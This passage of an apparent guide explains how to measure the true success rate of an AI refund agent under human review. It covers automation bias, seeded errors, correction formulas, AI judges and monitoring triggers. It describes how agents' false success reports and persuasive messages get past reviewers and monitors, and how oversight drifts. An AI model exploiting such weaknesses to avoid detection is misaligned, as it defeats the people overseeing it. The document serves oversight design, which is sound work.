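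The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed: one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third the weekend price. Each choice is a sensible reading of the question and gives a different saving. The researchers also changed their own standard. They had planned to score every answer in the second study as correct or incorrect, but realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid answer for some tasks.

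Experts don't apply a fixed standard either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) dispute the common assumption that scientists' ratings of research ideas are a fixed gold standard.

Some of these shifts are improvements, because people often learn what they want by seeing a first attempt. Others lower the standard to match what the agent delivered. The shop's reviewers might start to accept overpayments of a few pounds because customers don't complain about them, and the agent's success rate would rise without any change in its work.

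The evaluator can't prevent reviewers' standards from drifting but can make the drift visible. The reviewer first scores the case under the written definition, then proposes any change to it in a separate field. If several reviewers propose the same change, the evaluator can adopt it and rescore earlier cases. Each month, the evaluator can also mix in a few old cases for reviewers to judge again without seeing their previous verdicts. This would reveal drift that nobody has noticed or proposed as a change.

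### Explanations and evidence

Many review screens show an explanation of the system's answer, on the theory that people can judge an answer better if they know the reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in a field experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage*. They asked 72 experts and 156 volunteers to decide which of 48 real entries in a competition for ideas to improve global health should go on to the next round. Some judged alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

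Evaluators with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. For measurable criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Evaluators followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale on criteria that depend on opinion, where they had the fewest facts to check it against. This held for experts as well as volunteers.

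The team's later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, addresses whether this extra compliance improved decisions. Across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI did better than people alone, but the group given rationales did no better than the group given only recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have passed. The panel's view isn't ground truth, since nobody yet knows which ideas will work, but the experiment is still good evidence that a rationale can make people agree with a system more without improving their decisions.

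In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated explanations from the evidence behind them. Online workers checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups of workers different parts of this work and warned them that it might mislead. Their main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

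| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no significant gain overall. Quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A bare verdict didn't cause a statistically significant loss when wrong either, but a verdict with a confidence score did. Having the assistant argue for both sides had no measurable effect, perhaps because the workers ignored the arguments.

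In a later round, after the workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than working alone. A screen that helps new reviewers in the shop may therefore make them less accurate six months later.

Other experiments had less clear results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% when the explanation listed the factors behind the recommendation, and 70.9% when it was a predicted outcome. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes after reading its explanation and 37.5% after seeing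 only its confidence. But in their revised paper, the researchers reported that the differences between kinds of support weren't statistically significant, and concluded that none works best everywhere. The apparent benefit of confidence scores also conflicts with the result at DeepMind.

Designs that present evidence can fail too. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system designed to help people weigh the evidence themselves. Its users decided no better than people given ordinary recommendations or no AI, and they took longer than either group.

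The results favour showing reviewers evidence over explanations, but by a modest margin and mainly when people are new to the task. The case for evidence is stronger for an evaluator than for someone who just wants good decisions, because explanations pull reviewers towards the system's answer whether or not it is right, and an evaluator most needs to avoid that error.

### Practice, accountability and extra reviewers

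**Practice on failures** helps somewhat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who encountered a decision aid's rare failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not thoroughly enough. Coding agent users in *Looks Fine to Me* also caught more defects after learning which ones they had missed. The shop could train staff on its own false successes, showing each message beside the ledger entry that contradicts it. It would need to replace the examples regularly, because staff who practise only on missing payments may overlook payments to the wrong person.

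The effect of **accountability** depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But in an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, people acting as loan officers often chose not to see why an AI had marked an applicant as risky, although the explanation might have revealed race or gender bias. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid (Infobae, *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA*, 2026). A refund reviewer with a target for closed cases has a similar reason to skip the AI's explanation.

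Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't solve this, because if 1% of refunds fail, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. In research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to oversee an AI system becomes more expensive as the system becomes more reliable. The shop can avoid some of this cost by holding reviewers responsible for the evidence they record, which a manager can check whether or not the agent failed.

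A second reviewer catches the first reviewer's accidental mistakes. At DeepMind, the average worker judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of five or six workers judged 80.6% correctly. With quotations to help on the hardest sentences, voting reached 84.5%.

Majority voting makes a wrong judgement more likely when most reviewers share the same misunderstanding, such as a misreading of an unclear refund policy. If five annotators like those in the experiment by Beck and colleagues judged each figure independently and the majority decided, they would catch 96% of the misspelt numbers, up from 82% for one person. But they would catch only 18% of the figures that broke the reporting rules, down from 31%.

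Five reviews at six minutes each would also take half an hour of staff time per case. It takes less time to have two people judge separately and a senior colleague settle their disagreements.

**AI critics** are models that point out possible faults to a human reviewer, whereas AI judges deliver a verdict alone. Jain and colleagues summarise the earlier evidence on critics as promising but mixed. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critics that list more faults also tend to list more that don't exist, and the reviewer then spends time checking them.

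*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that combining people and AI helps only if they make different errors and someone can tell which to believe in each case. The gain is often small. In a test on varied tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that simply combining the human and AI judgements beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

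The DeepMind team raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by letting the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and giving the rest to people. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people had the quotations. This worked because the AI's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. A business would first have to establish that the same is true for its own cases.

In the refund shop, a critic should comment after the reviewer's first judgement and point to a record. A comment such as "Look at the rim of the fourth glass in the second photo" gives the reviewer something to check, rather than another verdict to agree with, such as "This refund appears too high."

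### What people add beyond finding errors

In most of these experiments, researchers give reviewers a question with a known answer and count the misses. A good enough AI critic could eventually do that work, but it couldn't fully replace the reviewer, because some of what people contribute isn't in the records.

A reviewer may need context that isn't in the log. The aquarium charged Washington state residents less, but Magentic-UI's agent consistently treated its users as non-residents there and as residents when it looked up a children's museum in the same city. In both cases, it took whichever route through the website needed fewer clicks. Nothing in the log was false, and only someone who knew where the family lived could tell that the answer was wrong for them. Similarly, the shop's staff may know that a supplier sent out a faulty batch of glasses last week, which makes a customer's blurry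 photo much more believable.

People also notice aims that nobody wrote down. One participant looking for restaurant recommendations wished the agent had asked about their budget and whether they were vegan. The customer with the broken glasses might have mentioned a dinner for six on Saturday. A refund of exactly £26.67 would meet the shop's definition of success but leave this customer with two usable glasses. A replacement set sent by Friday would have solved the problem. A reviewer who notices this need in the message has found a fault in the definition, even though the agent followed it.

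Reviewers also need to judge whether the result was worth having. Suppose the agent correctly refunds £3 for a missing teaspoon after asking the customer for three photos and a signed statement. Every check passes, but most customers would rather have given up the £3 than gone to that trouble. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on matters of human preference. That is true of the customer, but a reviewer is guessing at what the customer wanted. The shop could sometimes ask the customer instead.

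These observations often come too late to help the person concerned. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it beforehand through its task, limits and permissions. Reviewing a closed refund is auditing. A discovery about dinner parties becomes useful only when someone uses it to steer the agent, for instance by telling it to offer a replacement before a refund. The review form therefore needs a field for such observations, separate from the verdict, and someone needs to be responsible for reading them.

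## Measuring the reviewers and correcting the success rate

Even with a well-designed screen, the refund shop's reviewers will approve some failures and reject some correct work. The evaluator can still work out the agent's success rate from their approvals, but must first measure how often they make each mistake.

The calculation uses four quantities, each a share between 0 and 1:

- **p** is the true success rate, the share of the agent's reported successes that are real.
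- **q** is the approval rate, the share of those cases that reviewers approve.
- **a** is the acceptance rate for correct work, the share of real successes that reviewers approve.
- **c** is the catch rate, the share of failures that reviewers reject.

Reviewers approve most of the real successes, which adds pa to the approval rate. They also approve the failures they don't catch, which adds (1 − p)(1 − c). Together:

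q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − c)

The evaluator knows q and wants p. Multiplying out gives q = p(a + c − 1) + (1 − c), and therefore:

p = (q + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, because tests miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. In the refund shop, an approval corresponds to a positive test and a real success to having the disease. In epidemiology, *a* is called the test's sensitivity and *c* its specificity.

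### The refund agent's corrected success rate

Suppose that 8,000 of the agent's 10,000 reported successes are real, and that reviewers have an a of 0.97 and a c of 0.50. (These figures, and all the others about the shop below, are invented.)

| | Cases | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 8,000 | 7,760 | 240 |
| Failures | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,760 | 1,240 |

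The approval rate is 87.6%, nearly eight points above the true success rate. The formula gives (0.876 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.376 / 0.47, or 80%.

Suppose reviewers come to trust the agent and their catch rate falls to 0.30, while nothing else changes. They approve 1,400 failures instead of 1,000, and the approval rate rises to 91.6%. A manager's chart would show this growth in automation bias as a four-point improvement in the agent. An evaluator who keeps using the old catch rate in the formula would also overestimate the agent, calculating a success rate of 88.5% instead of the true 80%. If reviewers caught no failures, they would approve 97.6% of cases, and an agent that fails one case in five would appear to meet the shop's 3% limit.

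*READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in businesses, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. A shop that hasn't measured its catch rate can at least show how much the answer depends on it. With an approval rate of 87.6% and an a of 0.97, the true success rate could be any of these:

| Assumed catch rate | True success rate |
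|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 86% |
| 0.90 | 89% |

Even reporting 87.6% as the success rate means assuming that reviewers catch about 79% of failures. Few of the experiments on human review found a catch rate that high.

### Why an override rate can't settle the question

Some organisations track the override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer changes or rejects the system's output, to show that people are paying attention. When reviewers can only approve or reject, the override rate is simply 1 − q, so it is as ambiguous as the approval rate. Three very different months could produce the same figure:

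| Month | True success rate | a | c | Override rate | Failures approved, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive reviewers | 97% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 4.6% | 30 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 80% | 0.98 | 0.15 | 4.6% | 1,700 |
| Very good agent, distrustful reviewers | 99% | 0.96 | 0.65 | 4.6% | 35 |

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. It recommends examining the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, and reading individual cases.

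If the shop checked only the overrides, it would find that reviewers were right in 58% of them in the month with the good agent, 65% with the poor agent and 14% with the very good one, so the inattentive reviewers, who worked with the poor agent, would look best. Their inattention becomes obvious only in a sample of approvals, where about 18% would turn out to be failures, compared with less than 0.5% in the other two months.

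Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct refunds.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop can measure the catch rate, c, by planting known failures, called seeded errors, among the real cases. Suppose it plants 200 and reviewers catch 100. The estimate of c is 0.50, with a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.07 either way. Putting 0.43 and 0.57 into the formula gives success rates of about 76.5% and 82.6%.

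That range is too narrow because it assumes the shop knows a exactly. An error of one percentage point in a moves the estimated success rate by about 1.7 points, while the same error in c moves it by only 0.4, since there are four times as many successes as failures. The shop therefore needs to plant known-correct cases too.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all the sources of uncertainty. They wrote it for AI judges, but it works equally well for people. With n reviewed cases, f known failures and s known successes:

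variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/f + p² × a(1 − a)/s] / (a + c − 1)²

The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, and Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples. With 200 known failures and 200 known successes, the shop's margin is about five points, so the true success rate is plausibly between 75% and 85%.

The shop could instead choose 400 of the 10,000 cases at random and look each one up in the ledger. If 320 were successes, the estimate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about four points. This estimate would need no correction because it doesn't use the reviewers' approvals. It would be more precise than the corrected rate, even though the corrected rate also used 10,000 reviews.

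Lee and colleagues worked out when corrected verdicts from a judge are more precise than the same number of direct human labels. By their formula, even with unlimited verdicts, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right about 89% of the time if the true success rate is 80%, and about 97% of the time if the true rate is 97%. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

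The sample must come from all the cases the agent reported as successful, including those that reviewers rejected. A sample of complaints or suspicious cases would not represent them. Senior staff would also have to judge whether each of the 400 claims was valid, which would take 40 hours at six minutes a case.

The audit would also find about 80 failures, and the shop could count how many of them reviewers had approved. The margin of error on the reviewers' catch rate would be 11 percentage points. If the agent failed in only 3% of cases, the audit would find about 12 failures, which is too few to learn much about the catch rate, although the audit would still give a good estimate of the agent's failure rate. Seeded errors are most useful in that situation.

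### When the formula breaks down

A reviewer who approves 90% of cases without looking at them accepts 90% of successes and catches 10% of failures, so a + c = 1 and the formula divides by zero. No calculation can recover the success rate from these approvals, because the reviewer would approve 90% of cases however well the agent worked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies the formula to AI judges, therefore requires that a + c − 1 isn't zero.

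The formula is also unreliable when a + c is close to 1. If a is 0.97 and c is 0.10, an error of two percentage points in c moves the estimated success rate from 80% to about 72% or 84%. When c is 0.50, the same error moves it by less than one point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting a + c − 1, known as Youden's J, beside any corrected figure. It also advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low, since switching to another formula often won't be enough.

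The formula can give an impossible answer. If the shop's reviewers approved 98% of cases, it would give a success rate of 102%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, explains that a result below 0 or above 1 isn't consistent with the assumed error rates. According to a guide from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, the observed rate has to lie between 1 − c and a. For the shop, that range is 50% to 97%. A small excess could be chance, but a large one means somebody has measured a or c wrongly.

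A wrong catch rate can also produce a believable success rate. If reviewers catch 70% of the seeded errors but only 50% of real failures, the formula gives a success rate of 86%. The two catch rates can differ even when each seeded error is realistic, because people catch some kinds of error far more often than others, as they did in the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues. A shop that seeds mostly wrong amounts, when its agent's real errors are mostly payments of ineligible claims, will overestimate both how many failures its reviewers catch and how often its agent succeeds.

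### Making a seeded error

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, describes a method the shop could adapt. Somebody first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then introduces one known change. Suppose senior staff have confirmed that a customer was owed £20 for three broken glasses and received it. The shop copies the case, invents a new customer, and changes the payment so that it went to a different card, but leaves the agent's message as it was. If a reviewer approves this copy, the shop knows which fault the reviewer missed.

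The protocol also compares results under neutral instructions with results when people know to look for errors. The shop could give some reviewers the usual instructions and tell others that a batch contains mistakes. If both groups miss the wrong card, reviewers may not know how to check it. If only the first group misses it, reviewers know how to check it but don't usually do so.

Real failures from earlier audits make good seeded errors once the shop has changed the personal details. They are more realistic than errors staff would invent, but they include only failures that someone has already found.

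The shop should add seeded errors at the start of its process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls on AI companies to measure how reliably their whole process catches problems, including gaps in AI monitoring and failures by both the monitors and people. If an AI judge passes 60% of failures to the shop's reviewers, and the reviewers catch half of those, the process catches 30% of failures. Adding seeded errors only to the reviewers' queue would give a catch rate of 50%, because it would leave out the failures the judge doesn't pass on.

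### Seeded threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they notice a threat, and the machine shows whether the item was fictional. A message also appears if the screener misses the image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

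The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, where about 2.9% of bags contained a projected image. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items.

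Screeners who caught more projected images also did better in the covert tests. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so someone who catches 90% of the images probably won't catch 90% of real threats.

For the refund shop, this suggests that seeded errors are better for detecting a decline in reviewers' performance than for supplying the exact value of c. To get the level right, the shop should compare the catch rate on seeded errors with the catch rate on real failures from its audits. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that can be used for this:

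miss rate on the system's own failures / miss rate on independently seeded failures

If reviewers miss 50% of the agent's failures and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is about 1.7. Ghanem treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker shares the system's blind spots, but it could also mean that the seeded errors were too easy to catch. In either case, the shop shouldn't put the catch rate for seeded errors directly into the formula.

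Part of the gap at airports may come from unrealistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners judged that 24% of a sample of images had visible artifacts and 26% depicted unrealistic scenarios. About a third had at least one of these problems. Reviewers can also recognize a seeded refund as fake, for example if the customer has no earlier orders or the order number is out of sequence.

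Familiarity with the images is another possible cause. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but its hit rate still rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at their job or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because by then the scores no longer separate good screeners from very good ones.

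### Practical and ethical limits of seeding

Testing individuals takes far more seeded errors than testing a team. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. When the average hit rate was below 90%, it took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For scores with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If the shop divided its 200 seeded errors among ten reviewers, each would get 20, and a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of 22 points, too wide to discipline anyone fairly.

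Seeding can also change how reviewers behave. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to notice a target when targets are rare, and airports project threats partly to counteract this. If 1% of the agent's cases fail and the shop adds seeded errors to another 3%, reviewers will see about four times as many failures and may become more alert. Greater alertness would help customers, but the measured catch rate will apply only while the seeding continues.

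Immediate feedback can teach reviewers what they missed, but it has a similar drawback. Baggage screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the machine projected nothing. A refund reviewer who questions a case and learns that it isn't a test might relax in the same way. The shop could give feedback at the end of the week instead.

The shop can't measure *a* if it seeds only failures. The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms because it added threats to real bags, and screeners rejected many other bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles. Systems that show complete, prepared images can include harmless bags. The shop should likewise use complete cases, including some correct ones.

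Seeded errors must not harm anyone, so the software has to remove any that a reviewer approves before money moves or a customer gets a message. The shop also has to leave seeded cases out of its success rate and any data the supplier uses for training, or the agent could learn from approvals of deliberate failures. Some work is too urgent for this method. Invented patients in a busy doctor's queue would take time away from real ones, so a hospital could instead test the doctor on old cases outside working hours.

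Reviewers should know that the shop uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. The airport's screeners knew that the projected images were used to monitor their performance. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends giving the team anonymous results and studying why people missed particular errors. Coney cites no trial of this approach, but it fits the statistics, because the team's catch rate is much more reliable than any one person's.

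Companies can also learn from failures discovered later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether and how people reviewed each AI-made output, along with any defects found later, their severity and how long they took to find. The shop might discover in June that a refund approved in April went to the wrong card. This method gives only a minimum number of failures, because some are never discovered. It also makes recent months look better than earlier ones, since their failures have had less time to appear.

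### Blind double review

In blind double review, two people judge the same case without seeing the agent's answer or each other's judgments. If each reviewer misses half of the failures and their misses are unrelated, only a quarter of the failures will get past both reviewers.

Two reviewers who have read the same persuasive message are likely to make related mistakes. Suppose half of the agent's failures come with a message so convincing that each reviewer misses 90% of them, while each misses only 10% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 50% of all failures. If their mistakes are independent within each group, both miss 81% of the failures with convincing messages and 1% of the others. Together they miss 41% of all failures, compared with 25% if their mistakes were independent across all failures.

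Ghanem expresses this for a builder and a checker of software, but the same equation applies to two reviewers:

chance that both fail = product of their average failure rates + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two reviewers tend to fail on the same cases. In the example it is 0.41 − 0.25, or 0.16. Ghanem stresses that independence is a property of a pair of reviewers, not of a single person, and that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

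Shared mistakes also distort a method of estimating the catch rate without ground truth. Suppose two reviewers each catch 100 failures, and 50 of these are the same cases. The first reviewer has caught half of the failures the second one found, so if their judgements are independent, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 50% and there are about 200 failures in total. But with the convincing messages, the two would have 82 failures in common. The same calculation would then give a catch rate of 82% and only 122 failures, when the true figures are still 50% and 200. The reviewers therefore appear more accurate when the agent's messages influence both of them more strongly.

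*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) supports the concern with an experiment on flight tasks that compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong directives. Training about automation bias reduced the wrong actions but not the missed events. Adding a second person to the ordinary approval screen may therefore achieve very little. The experiment doesn't show that blind double review fails, because the crew members worked together with the same aid.

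Hiding the agent's answer doesn't make two people fully independent either. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. So the shop should still take a sample of the cases where the two people agree and check it against the best available ground truth.

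### Combining an AI judge with audited cases

An audit ignores everything an AI judge could contribute about the other 9,600 cases. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, uses both. It takes the judge's average score on the unchecked cases and corrects it by the judge's average error on the checked ones:

estimate = judge's average on unchecked cases + average of (true result − judge's score) on checked cases

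Suppose the judge passes 84.4% of the 9,600 unchecked refunds. In a random audit of 400 others, 81% succeeded according to the ledger, but the judge passed 85.5%. The judge's pass rate was 4.5 points too high in the audit, so the estimated success rate for the unchecked refunds is 84.4 − 4.5 = 79.9%.

The audit alone would have given 81%. The judge's scores suggest that the audited cases were a little better than the rest, and the method adjusts for this. If the judge passes 98% of real successes and 30% of failures, the margin of error falls from about four points to 2.8. Without the judge, the shop would need about 800 audited cases to get the same precision.

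*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's scores in both parts of the formula by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's scores, and setting it to 1 gives the calculation above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate.

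A poor judge won't spoil the estimate, but it may not be worth paying for. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that a judge becomes useful when the squared correlation between its scores and human labels reaches about 0.4. At that level, each human label is worth about 1.5 labels used without a judge. The judge in the example reaches 0.56. The shop could use its reviewers' approvals instead of the judge's scores, but at a catch rate of 0.50, the approvals' squared correlation with the ledger would be only 0.33.

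*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, which uses automatic scores to organise the sample that humans review, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost. For example, the shop could divide the 10,000 cases into the 1,560 that the judge fails and the 8,440 that it passes, then audit 100 chosen at random from the first group and 300 from the second. If the audits found 90 failures in the first sample and 21 in the second, the shop would estimate 1,560 × 90% + 8,440 × 7%, or about 1,995 failures. That gives a success rate of 80% with a margin of about 2.6 points, which is as good as the more elaborate method. The shop has to weight the groups by size, because pooling the 400 cases would give a failure rate of 28% instead of 20%.

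### Reusing old corrections

Auditing new cases every month costs money, so an evaluator may want to reuse the judge's error rates from an earlier month. Whether this works depends on what has changed. Suppose the agent's true success rate drops from 80% to 60%, while the judge still passes 98% of successes and 30% of failures. The judge will now pass 70.8% of cases. Subtracting the 4.4 points by which it overstated the earlier success rate gives 66.4%. This is too high because the judge mostly errs by passing failures, and there are now more failures. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the correct rate, (0.708 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason.

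The correction fails, though, if the judge's error rates change. Fiedler studied evaluations that measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct its verdicts on another's. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, barely better than guessing. Using one correction for both models on these questions could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. In simulations where J differed enough between models, the shared correction did more harm than using the raw verdicts.

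A new version of the refund agent could cause the same problem if it wrote more confidently and the judge then passed, say, 50% of its failures instead of 30%. The shop therefore needs to audit a new set of cases after every change to the agent, the judge or the review screen. Its monthly report should give the raw approval rate, the values of a and c, the number of cases used to measure each, the date they were measured, and the corrected success rate with its margin.

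## Running the monitoring and meeting the rules

A single audit shows how the refund agent performed in one month. To stay up to date, the shop needs a routine that specifies who or what checks each case and what happens when the results are poor.

### Three routes for a case

Software checks every case against the records once the five-day deadline has passed. It looks for a ledger payment that matches the amount the agent promised, an identity check made before the agent opened the order, and staff approval for anything above £200. This finds the cracked kettle case without anyone reading the agent's message.

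There is some evidence that such checks would find many errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, so the percentages are approximate. Because the study includes only failed runs, it doesn't measure how many false alarms a check would raise on successful work.

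Some cases also go to a person because something flagged them. The shop's flags are:

- a failed record check
- a claim above £200
- a high suspicion score from an AI judge or classifier
- a customer who writes again or disputes the charge
- an agent's own admission that it couldn't finish.

Finally, software randomly selects some cases for a person to judge, whether or not anything flagged them. It selects them after the agent has closed them, and neither the reviewers nor the supplier can influence the selection.

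Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents. Every team that used an AI judge paired it with human review. Experts reviewed the cases where the judge had low confidence, and people also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones.

### Why the random share must never fall to zero

A manager who needs to save hours will want to cut the random sample first because it will look like a waste of time. If the agent fails in 3% of cases, reviewers will find nothing wrong in about 388 of 400 random cases, while perhaps one in six flagged cases will be a failure.

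But flags catch only the kinds of failure that somebody anticipated. Suppose the agent starts wrongly telling customers that sale items can't be returned. It makes no payment, so the ledger shows no discrepancy, and most customers believe the agent and leave. If people review only flagged cases, the whole organisation misses the problem, which is an omission error.

If a new fault affects a share r of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one of them is:

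chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Random cases per month | Fault in 1% of cases | Fault in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |

Even a small sample is far better than none, but the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. A sample of 400 cases will often contain no example of a rare fault, so the shop also needs the flags.

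The random sample also shows whether the flags still catch failures. Suppose reviewers find 150 failures among flagged cases in June and 90 in July (invented figures). The agent may have improved, or an update to the AI judge may have made it worse at detecting failures. Without the random sample, the shop would probably assume the agent had improved. But if the sample shows a higher failure rate among unflagged cases than before, the judge is the likelier explanation.

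### One month at the refund shop

In the following plan, nobody clicks "approve" on all 10,000 cases. All the figures are invented.

| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic record check | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged cases, other than large claims | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Claims above £200, judged before payment | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| Random sample, judged without the agent's answer | 400 | 6 | 40 |
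| Second independent judgement on part of that sample | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Seeded cases, half of them failures and half correct | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Settling disagreements | | | 10 |
| Monthly report and meeting | | | 15 |
| Total | | | 165 |

That is about one full-time job, compared with 1,000 hours to give every case the full independent review. The plan leaves out the engineer who maintains the record check and the staff who correct failed refunds.

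1. **On the first working day,** the evaluator records which versions of the agent, the AI judge, the refund policy and the review screen are in use, and confirms the definition of success and the triggers for action.
2. **Every day,** software checks the cases that have reached their deadline, and reviewers work through the flags.
3. **Every Monday,** software draws 100 cases from those that reached their deadline the week before. Drawing them weekly means that a sudden fault can surface within days instead of at the end of the month.
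4. **In the last week,** the evaluator calculates the failure rate from the random sample alone, and reports it with its margin to the person who decides what the agent may do.

The flagged cases stay out of the calculation in step 4 unless the random draw also picked them.

### When to look closer, narrow the agent's work or halt it

The shop should agree on its triggers before it needs them, because a manager facing a bad month can always find a reason to wait for another week of data. These examples are invented.

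| Response | Trigger | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer look: read 50 more cases within two days | 13 to 19 failures in the month's random sample of 400, or any warning sign in the reviewers' figures | The evaluator, at any reviewer's request |
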